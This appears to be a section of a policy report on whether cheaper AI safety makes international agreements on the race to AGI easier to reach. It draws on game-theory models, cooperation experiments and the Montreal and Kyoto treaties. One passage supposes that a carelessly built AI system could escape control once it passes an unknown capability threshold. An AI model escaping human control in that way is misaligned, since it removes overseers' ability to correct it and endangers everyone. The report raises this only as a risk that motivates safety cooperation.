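In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game turns into the other. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, two countries choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. A country on the baseline path keeps building AI, so an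 agreement to stay on that path is more like a safety-standard agreement than a pause.

The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but a country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust game if it is smaller.

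For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does. If c is 25, neither wants to accelerate alone.

In this model, a country should stay on the baseline path if it is more than 64% confident that its rival will do so. Accelerating gains the country 16 in expectation whatever its rival does, but it adds the loss of 25 only if the rival would otherwise have stayed on the baseline path. If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer that loss anyway. The threshold is therefore 16/25, or 64%. An agreement with good verification could give each country that much confidence.

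In the RAND model, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate always accelerates too, however large c is, so the model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because in their model only the winner's system is dangerous. A state that pauses while its rival races might still win, so if the two are equals, pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12%. That reduction justifies pausing if C is large enough. If any reckless project could cause a catastrophe whether or not it won, caution by one side would achieve less, and the RAND result would be closer to the truth.

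Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose the countries accelerate for good after any breach, and their earnings before AGI arrives are the same whatever they do. With a gain of 16 and c at 10, which made the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 62.5%. An agreement is easier to keep while AGI is distant, because a country that cheats gets its advantage only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. Cheating would be more attractive if a country earned extra by accelerating alone. The threat of punishment works only if each country can detect a breach.

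*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, extends a race model to include risks that accumulate over time and suggests that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a state expects its rival to go ahead

A greater danger does nothing to slow the race in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model the race is already under way, and each state decides whether to deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. The state that deploys it pays I and keeps a share 1 − S of the benefit, while the follower gets the share S. A catastrophe costs each of them D. Their payoffs are:

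- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. If π = 80%, S = 10%, D = 100 and I = 10, a state prefers to lead once V exceeds 15.6, even though it expects a loss from deploying until V reaches 41.7. At V = 30, the leader's expected payoff is −8.4 and the follower's is −17.6. Tan calls the range between the two limits the "suicide region". If D rises to 400, the lower limit stays at 15.6 and the upper limit rises to 125, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

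Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives both sides more reason to wait. In Tan's AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a state, because its rival deploys AGI instead.

The follower's payoff therefore applies only if somebody deploys. If both states could wait and get 0, they would be in a trust game, in which each would prefer waiting to leading at −8.4 and would want to lead only if it expected the other to deploy. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues model countries before a race begins, whereas he assumes by default that the opponent is accelerating. So the two models differ mainly in what a state can expect of its rival. If D rose to 400, a state that was sure its rival would deploy would still not hold back, but the leader's payoff would fall to −68.4, so both states would gain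 much more from an agreement that made waiting credible.

Better safety methods have mixed effects in this example. If π rises from 80% to 95%, the region shrinks to values of V between 13.2 and 17.5. States deploy somewhat earlier but are much less likely to do so at an expected loss.

If a state believes that only its own system has become safer, it has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. With D = 100 and chances of 95% and 80%, the premium is 15. Sharing the safety method with the rival would remove the premium.

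Tan also proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize. In the example with π = 80% and D = 100, giving the follower 40% of the benefit closes the region completely. States would then deploy only when they expected to gain. But the follower would have to trust the winner of a race for world leadership to hand over that share.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines why a state might think it has to race. The usual argument is that AGI is possible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that rivals are already racing. Supporters of racing add that it would bring AGI's benefits sooner, and that slowing AI would slow alignment research, since researchers learn most from advanced systems. And if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become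 decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing is dangerous even for the winner and may not bring it world domination. They accept that racing might be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that a state can influence its rival through deterrence and offers of cooperation.

They warn that, besides loss of control and misuse, racing could lead to a build-up of smaller disruptions or to a preventive war. Cheap alignment might make such a war more likely, because a state has more to fear from a rival's AI if it expects the AI to obey the rival.

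Once alignment is cheap, the race could stay a trust game only if the remaining dangers were large. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's figures, cheap safety made rushing alone worth 98 to a country and mutual restraint worth about 69. That country would prefer restraint only if rushing alone carried at least a 30% chance of a war that destroyed everything it valued.

The newest version of the argument, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It urges the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. It adds that AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so states are likely to disagree about who is ahead. This makes all of these models hard to apply, because the players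 in them usually know the size of the gap between them.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by offering it technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) explore this in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of basic AI, which brings economic benefits. At some unknown point, a further discovery produces transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

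Under the proposed deal, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the states stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research, which means giving up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

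In some cases, the deal works only if the gap is moderate. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader considers it too small a threat to make the deal worthwhile.

Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the laggard would accept the deal at every gap, but the leader is no longer willing to share at any gap because it has less to lose by letting the race happen.

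Sharing technology can sustain an agreement to hold back where payments alone would fail. If the leader only paid the laggard, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing while it still had a chance. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

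Stafford and Trager also test the deal under secrecy. In one version of their model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, and in another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. In both versions, the deal still works for some parameter values, although secrecy rules it out in some cases where it would otherwise work. The deal therefore doesn't always require perfect verification, but neither version includes both kinds of secrecy at once.

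Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, so their results have little direct bearing on the alignment tax. But they show how a lower risk of accidents could undermine the bargain. A laggard that is too far behind to win may still do research for its economic benefits. The leader's main reason to share knowledge with such a laggard is to prevent the accidents its research would cause. If those accidents became rare or mild, the leader could stop sharing and the laggard would start its own research. There would then be two research programmes, although each would be safer.

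### Pauses and safety standards when racing becomes safer

The case for a pause is weaker still if pausing delays the benefits of AI. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model, each pausing state loses 0.1 from the delay, a tenth of the value of a safe win. With equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the value of C needed for a mutual pause then rises from 1.6 to 2.4 when racing carries a 15% risk, and from 3.8 to about 23 when it carries a 1% risk.

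Lower danger therefore makes a pause agreement depend much more on what states would lose by delaying. At a 1% risk, a government would still want to pause if it considered human extinction hundreds of times worse than losing the race, though probably not if it thought of loss of control as a severe but recoverable disaster.

In the RAND example, each country would need to be 64% confident that its rival would comply before agreeing to a safety standard. That figure is the gain from accelerating alone, 16, divided by the loss from the added risk, 25. If safety work slowed a country less, so that its chance of being first against an accelerating rival rose from 30% to 45%, the gain would fall from 16 to 4 and the required confidence to 16%. The countries could then rely on weaker verification, which supports the claim that less burdensome safety work makes agreements easier to reach.

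If acceleration became less dangerous while the tax stayed the same, each country would need more confidence in the other. It would need to be 89% confident if c fell from 25 to 18, and no amount of confidence would be enough if c fell below 16. When both the tax and the danger fall, the result depends on which falls faster. With a gain of 4 and c at 10, each country needs to be 40% confident in the other. If c falls to 3 with the same gain, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though safety slows them very little.

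## Experiments on cost, temptation and cooperation

The models describe what players would do if they calculated correctly. Experimenters can pay people to play similar games and count how often they cooperate when the payoffs change. Most of this research concerns the prisoner's dilemma in general, but one recent experiment is about an AI race.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The race builds on a formal game from *To regulate or not* (2019). Each participant ran a company, competed against one other participant, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted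 at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the percentage of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

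Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants weren't. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was significantly more reckless than the others. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict what they did in the race.

A Safe choice gave up half a step and 1.4 points in all three groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether cheaper safety makes people more careful. It varied the danger of being reckless, but only the danger to the reckless company itself. This is closer to the harm h in the worked game than to the tax t.

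The payoffs may explain why more danger made so little difference. If both companies choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it has only a 10% risk of losing everything, so its expected earnings are about 99 points. (These figures are original calculations from the experiment's rules.) A half-step lead is enough to decide the race, much as the fixed competitive advantage is in the worked game.

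The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign participants to lead or trail, so positions resulted from earlier choices. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

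There is better evidence that participants copied their rivals. After choosing Safe, participants had 80% to 90% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. But in the analysis planned beforehand, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. If the copying is real, an agreement could help by preventing the first Unsafe choice.

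### Does a smaller temptation raise cooperation?

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma come closer to varying how much a player gives up by showing restraint. Economists measure the temptation to defect (T − R in the earlier notation) and the risk of cooperating (P − S), which is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. They also measure what each player gains from mutual cooperation (R − P).

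Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained how often people cooperated when they met only once, while temptation best explained how often they cooperated in games with a fixed number of rounds. Writing for LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that policies that make cooperation less risky are probably more promising than attempts to reduce temptation.

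In the worked game, a lower safety tax reduces both the temptation and the risk, which are always equal, and makes mutual safety worth more. A lower tax should therefore help whichever of these three incentives matters most. If it reduced only the temptation, the experiments would be a problem for the complement claim.

Experiments haven't settled how risk and temptation affect cooperation. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 73 of Mengel's games in which people met once or changed partners every round. Both papers express risk as a percentage of P and temptation as a percentage of T. Across all 73 games, cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower when risk was 10 points higher, and temptation had almost no effect. But some of these games were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others the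 players could earn more in total if one defected and the other cooperated than if both cooperated. In the 36 games with neither problem, neither risk nor temptation had a statistically significant effect.

Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, changing one incentive at a time. In one pair of games, mutual cooperation paid 500, mutual defection paid 200 and a cooperator who met a defector got 90. Only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator changed:

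| Participants | Cooperation when defecting paid 600 | Cooperation when defecting paid 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Students, eight games each | 49% | 36% |
| Online workers, eight games each | 59% | 47% |
| Online workers, one game each | 61% | 59% |

People who played all eight games in the study cooperated less when the temptation was higher. The 1,609 people who saw only one game hardly responded to the temptation, although there were enough of them to detect a sizeable effect. Perhaps people notice a temptation mainly when they can compare it with another. A government that watches the cost of safety fall from year to year can make such a comparison, so it may respond too, but this is a guess based on how individuals behave.

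The most consistent result was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation brought larger gains. This supports the claim that cheaper safety makes agreements easier to reach. It may do so mainly by making an agreement more valuable, and less by reducing the gain from cheating, which the claim's supporters usually emphasise.

Many people also cooperated in these one-off games, even though defecting always paid more. Real behaviour seems to change more gradually than in the worked game, so as the tax falls, some decision-makers might start cooperating well before it reaches the lower limit, while others might still not cooperate once it is below that limit.

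### Repeated games

Repeated games are a better comparison for states. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ. Most participants kept the same partner until the game ended, then started a new game with someone else.

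Dal Bó and Fréchette divide the temptation by the gain from mutual cooperation to get g, and divide the risk by the same gain to get ℓ. In the worked game, both are 4 when the tax is 15 and 0.5 when it is 8. Across the pooled experiments, reducing g by 1 raised the chance that a player opened with cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the first repeated game, 12 in the seventh and 16 in the fifteenth. Reducing ℓ also raised this chance.

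The next table applies their estimates to the worked game, with δ at 0.895. A tax of 12.5 makes g and ℓ both equal to 2, within the range the experiments covered. The figures for a tax of 8 are the survey's predictions for a game with the same g and ℓ, and those for a tax of 12.5 are this report's calculations.

| Tax (t) | Opening cooperation, first repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
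| 12.5 | 42% | 36% | 40% |
| 8 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Cheaper restraint increases cooperation from the start, and the effect doubles as players gain experience. Governments won't be able to repeat an AI race fifteen times, so the first column is probably the better guide to how they would behave.

Cooperation can fail even when players are patient enough to sustain it. In one of the pooled experiments, the temptation g was only 0.09, so cooperation was sustainable for any δ above about 0.08. But Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that 49% of players defected in every round when δ was 0.5. When δ was 0.75, the estimated share who always defected fell from 66% with g at 2.57 to 11% with g at 0.67, and to zero with g at 0.09. The risk ℓ also fell, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to lower temptation.

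How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate is a better predictor of cooperation. Players cooperated at high rates only where they needed little confidence. In the worked game, a state that gives next year 90% of the weight it gives this year must be 44% confident at a tax of 15 and 6% confident at a tax of 8. An agreement is sustainable in theory at both taxes, but the experiments suggest that it is much more likely to last at the lower one.

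This evidence also makes the two claims harder to tell apart. The participants signed no agreement and sustained cooperation by punishing defection, usually by copying a partner's last move or by never cooperating with that partner again. This informal arrangement worked better when restraint cost less. That could mean that agreements become easier to keep, which supports the complement claim, or that states may not need to write them down, which supports the substitution claim.

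Both replies depend on each side seeing what the other does. In all the games in this comparison, players learned their partner's choice after every round. If states can hide unsafe development from each other, they might need a formal agreement just to allow inspections.

### Avoiding a shared catastrophe

In a prisoner's dilemma, each defection does a fixed amount of damage. Some dangers instead have a threshold, and nothing terrible happens until the group crosses it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments on how uncertainty about such a threshold affects cooperation. The experiments build on the theory in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012).

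*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* concludes that fear of crossing a catastrophic threshold makes collective action "virtually assured" when people know where the threshold is. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but cooperation collapses when people are unsure where the threshold lies.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Two states can each buy units of restraint at a price of 1, and a catastrophe would cost each state 30. They know that 20 units in total will prevent it, and each has promised 10. Neither wants to drop a unit, because it would save 1 and lose 30. If the damage is equally likely to be 20 or 40, the expected loss is still 30, so both states still have reason to keep their promises.

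Now suppose the number of units needed could be anything from 0 to 40. Each unit then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one fortieth, which is worth 0.75 to each state. A unit costs 1, so the states are again in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither buys any units even though each one is worth 1.5 to the two of them together.

The price of restraint also matters. If a unit cost 0.7 instead of 1, each state would buy units without any agreement, because the price would be below the 0.75 that a unit is worth to it. Narrowing the uncertainty could also secure restraint. If the states knew that the number was between 15 and 25, each unit in that range would be worth 3, and a promise to share the cost of 25 units would hold at the original price. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line between success and failure in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about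 Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty close to it.

Pledges did not solve the problem. In threshold experiments of this kind, groups that knew the threshold mostly paid what they had promised, but groups without that knowledge promised less than they had proposed and then paid even less.

In AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which a carelessly built system escapes control, but nobody knows what that level is. If the results carry over to AI, disagreement about when loss of control could happen is a bigger obstacle to a pause agreement than disagreement about how terrible it would be. Cheap safety methods would partly offset this obstacle, but better evidence about the threshold might help diplomacy as much as lowering the cost of safety.

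### From participants to governments

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, playing anonymously for a few pounds or dollars. In the study by Gächter and colleagues, online workers cooperated in 3.9 of the eight games on average and students in 3.0, but cooperation fell by a similar amount in both groups when temptation rose. Cooperation rates from the laboratory are a poor guide to rates between Washington and Beijing, though the direction of an effect probably generalizes better.

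The small stakes in these experiments may not be a serious problem. Gächter and colleagues cite experiments on related games in which larger payments made little difference, although no experimenter can offer stakes like national survival. The participants' anonymity is harder to dismiss, because governments know their rivals, talk to them, take advice and answer to voters or a ruling party. They can also remember past betrayals for decades. Some of these differences favour cooperation and others work against it, so it is hard to say which way the experiments are biased.

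Simulation exercises address part of this problem, because people who work on policy can play governments and companies and negotiate face to face. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have used simulation games to study AI races. Facilitators of such games can notice considerations that a two-choice experiment leaves out, such as the arguments that persuade a team to race. But to measure the effect of a lower alignment tax, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times, with a low tax in some runs and a high one in others, and count how many teams built safely, signed an agreement or broke one.

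## What environmental treaties show about cheap compliance

Environmental treaties show how governments behave when a precaution costs them money and much of the benefit goes to other countries. No court can force a state to join such a treaty or keep its promises. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

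The economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties of this kind in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they could do little to improve on what countries would do separately. Wide participation was possible mainly where the treaty had little to add.

### Why a treaty that everyone signs may achieve little

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simple version. Suppose ten countries share a pollution problem. A country that cleans up pays a cost, and its cleanup is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Treaty members decide together, so they clean up only if the number of members exceeds the cost to each.

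If the cost is 2.5, a treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets a benefit of 3 and pays 2.5, for a gain of 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop cleaning up and it would get nothing. A fourth country gets 3 by staying outside and would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays outside. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table, which uses invented costs:

| Cost to each country | Members of the treaty | Joint gain if all ten clean up | Joint gain from the treaty |
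|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | None needed | 0 | 0 |

The gains from a treaty are measured against what countries would do without one. At a cost of 0.5, every country cleans up anyway, so a treaty adds nothing.

This is a problem for the complement claim. When the cost of cleaning up falls from 9.5 to 2.5, cooperation becomes far more valuable, yet membership falls from ten to three. Countries stay in the treaty only because the other members would stop cleaning up if one of them left. Once cleaning up is cheap enough for a small group to continue alone, other countries can benefit without paying.

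The problem comes from having many countries. Barrett finds that when there are only two, both always join the treaty, because neither can leave and still count on the other to clean up.

Lower costs don't always reduce participation. In Barrett (1995), *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural services*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, countries also choose how much to clean up, and each extra unit costs more than the last. In an example with ten countries, three join. The treaty raises joint benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise them to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. If the cost of cleaning up were halved, each country would do twice as much on its own, but still only three would join, and the improvement missed by not cooperating fully would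 double.

Both examples assume identical countries. Finus and McGinty (2015) let costs and benefits differ between countries, and find that some kinds of difference help cooperation and can even reverse Barrett's result. Barrett's model also lets members punish a free rider only by doing less cleanup themselves. Trade penalties can change the result. In the ten-country example, a country that stays outside saves the 2.5 its cleanup would cost but loses the 1 it would gain from that cleanup, so it comes out ahead by 1.5. Any penalty above 1.5 would therefore bring in all ten countries. If cleanup cost 6.5, the penalty would have to be above 5.5.

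Cheaper compliance makes a wide agreement easier to reach if members are able and willing to punish outsiders. Without such penalties, it may only make free riding safer.

### High compliance and shallow promises

States keep most of the treaties they sign, so some scholars have concluded that treaties need little enforcement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds that states mostly sign treaties they expect to keep easily. The paper compares them to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to simpler music.

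Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% against each other. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a breach leads to two periods of retaliation. A cut of more than about 37% can't be sustained even if the retaliation never ends.

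By this measure, a treaty can become shallower without any change to its text. If a new technology makes the required behaviour cheap enough that states would adopt it without the treaty, compliance will be high but the treaty will have very little effect on what states do.

High compliance can have causes other than low cost, though. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner installed them. The new rule was harder to evade than the old one. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000.

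Downs and colleagues also concede that cost matters a good deal. They think changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they object that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes. Price changes can also work against a treaty, as when cheaper nuclear weapons put strain on efforts to stop their spread.

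### The Montreal Protocol

People often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as proof that cheap technology makes agreement possible. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the first cuts were easy. American consumers soon reduced their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and American CFC production for sprays fell by nearly 95% at little cost.

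Other uses were harder to replace. American companies began looking for substitutes, but DuPont, the largest producer, kept lobbying against strict controls. In 1986, after significant progress on substitutes, American industry began to change its position, and DuPont supported an international freeze. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear. CFCs weren't especially profitable, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public, and American companies probably expected to do well in the market for replacements.

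Around the same time, the EPA estimated what the treaty would be worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States makes the cuts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **All countries join the treaty** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

These figures are based on a projection of skin cancers as far ahead as 2165, so they depend heavily on how much weight one gives the distant future. The EPA may also have had an interest in showing that the treaty was worthwhile. But the President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion, which helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration.

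On these estimates, the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the cuts had cost 65 times as much. The policy would therefore have been worthwhile for the country as a whole even without cheap substitutes. The substitutes mattered more politically, because they gave industry and consumers little reason to resist. The Montreal Protocol is as much a case of great danger (a very large h in the worked game at the start) as of cheap precautions (a small t).

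### What the treaty added

If countries gained so much by acting alone, the treaty may have been unnecessary. Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban these chemicals even if no other country did. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom Downs and colleagues quote, concluded that the treaty recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts came before countries ratified it.

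The negotiations don't quite fit this account. The United States proposed a 95% cut and the European Community wanted only a freeze, so the 50% cut they agreed on was more than Europe had been willing to offer. Britain was particularly reluctant, partly because its government wanted to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC producer. Sunstein also notes that countries may have made some of the early cuts because they knew a treaty was coming.

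The treaty's effect is clearest over the long run. The EPA's projections of ozone loss were:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | 15.7% | 50% |
| **United States acts alone** | 10.4% | 49% |
| **All countries join the treaty** | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the damage by some decades but made almost no difference after that, because other countries' emissions were growing. If all the industrial countries had acted, the delay would have been longer, but poorer countries could still have expanded production.

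Developing countries had less reason to sign the Montreal Protocol. India and China noted that nations with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of all CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years, then required them to halve it over the next ten. Richer countries also supported them through a fund that began at $400 million.

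The treaty also restricted trade between members and non-members. This discouraged companies from moving production to a country that hadn't signed, a risk DuPont had raised. It also gave countries a reason to join that was unrelated to the ozone layer, much like the penalty in the ten-country example. Cheap substitutes made the fund and the trade measures more practical. Without them, a fund of a few hundred million dollars could not have compensated poorer countries for giving up refrigeration.

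In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate several CFCs by 2000. Imperial Chemical Industries had by then realized it could profit from substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a clear timetable. Innovation made the cuts cheaper than the EPA had forecast. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the treaty and global emissions had fallen by over 95%.

Cheap substitutes were probably the main reason rich countries were willing to start making cuts. The treaty was the main reason poorer countries took part and production didn't move elsewhere, and it partly explains the speed of the later cuts.

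The treaty also deserves some credit for the substitutes. American regulation in the 1970s had given companies a reason to look for them, and companies were more willing to develop them if they expected a worldwide market, which the treaty helped to create. Compliance was cheap partly because of the treaty, so the history can't show what cheap substitutes would have achieved without one.

### The Kyoto Protocol

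The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrial countries. It came into force in 2005 without the United States. President George W. Bush had rejected it in 2001, saying it would seriously harm the economy and citing a 95–0 Senate vote. China ratified it but had no obligation to reduce its emissions. Canada later withdrew. The countries that kept binding targets for 2008 to 2012 met them, some by buying emission credits.

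Sunstein attributes the different outcomes mainly to what American officials thought were the costs and benefits of each treaty. Some of the most influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied. During the Clinton administration, some studies found that Kyoto would be cheap, but few people believed them, even within the executive branch. In the terms of the worked game, on the estimates officials believed, the Montreal Protocol was below the lower limit for the United States, where a state takes precautions unprompted, and Kyoto was above the upper limit, where even mutual precautions aren't worth their cost, so neither was a prisoner's dilemma for the Americans. Sunstein doesn't endorse these estimates, and he thinks a better-designed climate treaty would benefit the world.

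Britain resisted controls on CFCs but later became a leading supporter of controls on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Differences in cost and benefit might explain these changes, but a general American dislike of environmental treaties can't.

The comparison still can't isolate the effect of cost, because Kyoto offered the United States smaller benefits as well as higher costs than Montreal did. Kyoto also had no trade measures, and Barrett considers the lack of any deterrent to free riding a crucial difference. In a 2008 response, Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein had played down the differences between the two problems and relied too much on cost-benefit analysis.

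*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that trade penalties strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, so a country that imposed such penalties could do itself a lot of harm. Barrett instead recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

### Breakthrough technologies and cheap clean power

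Barrett (2009) wrote that existing technologies could reduce emissions significantly, but that stabilising the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere would take a technological revolution. In a 2006 paper, he had already considered whether such a breakthrough would make climate treaties work better and concluded that in general it would not, according to the summary in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2010).

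The ten-country example suggests why. If a new technology still costs a country more than the country itself gains from it, the country has a reason to free ride. If it costs less, the country will adopt it without a treaty.

Barrett made an exception for technologies that become more attractive as more countries adopt them. Suppose a country gains 2 from using a clean technology, which costs it 5 minus 0.5 for every country using it, itself included. The first country would pay 4.5 to gain 2, so no country starts. Once six have adopted it, the seventh pays only 1.5, and the rest will follow without any threat of punishment. A treaty then only has to bring in the first six, and a cheaper technology would reduce that number.

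*Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, also by Barrett, considers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost per ton. Under some conditions, even this expensive option greatly increases cooperation. A likely reason is that only a large group would find the machines worth using, so if one country left, the others would stop using them, as in the first row of the ten-country table.

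Other economists are more hopeful about agreements to develop technology. Hoel and de Zeeuw find that treaties become more stable when they focus on the research phase of a breakthrough. Carraro and Buchner (2004), in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol*, explore replacing emission limits with cooperation on innovation, reasoning that countries have much less incentive to free ride on it. A plausible explanation is that members can share inventions with each other and withhold them from outsiders, but can't exclude outsiders from the benefits of a stable climate.

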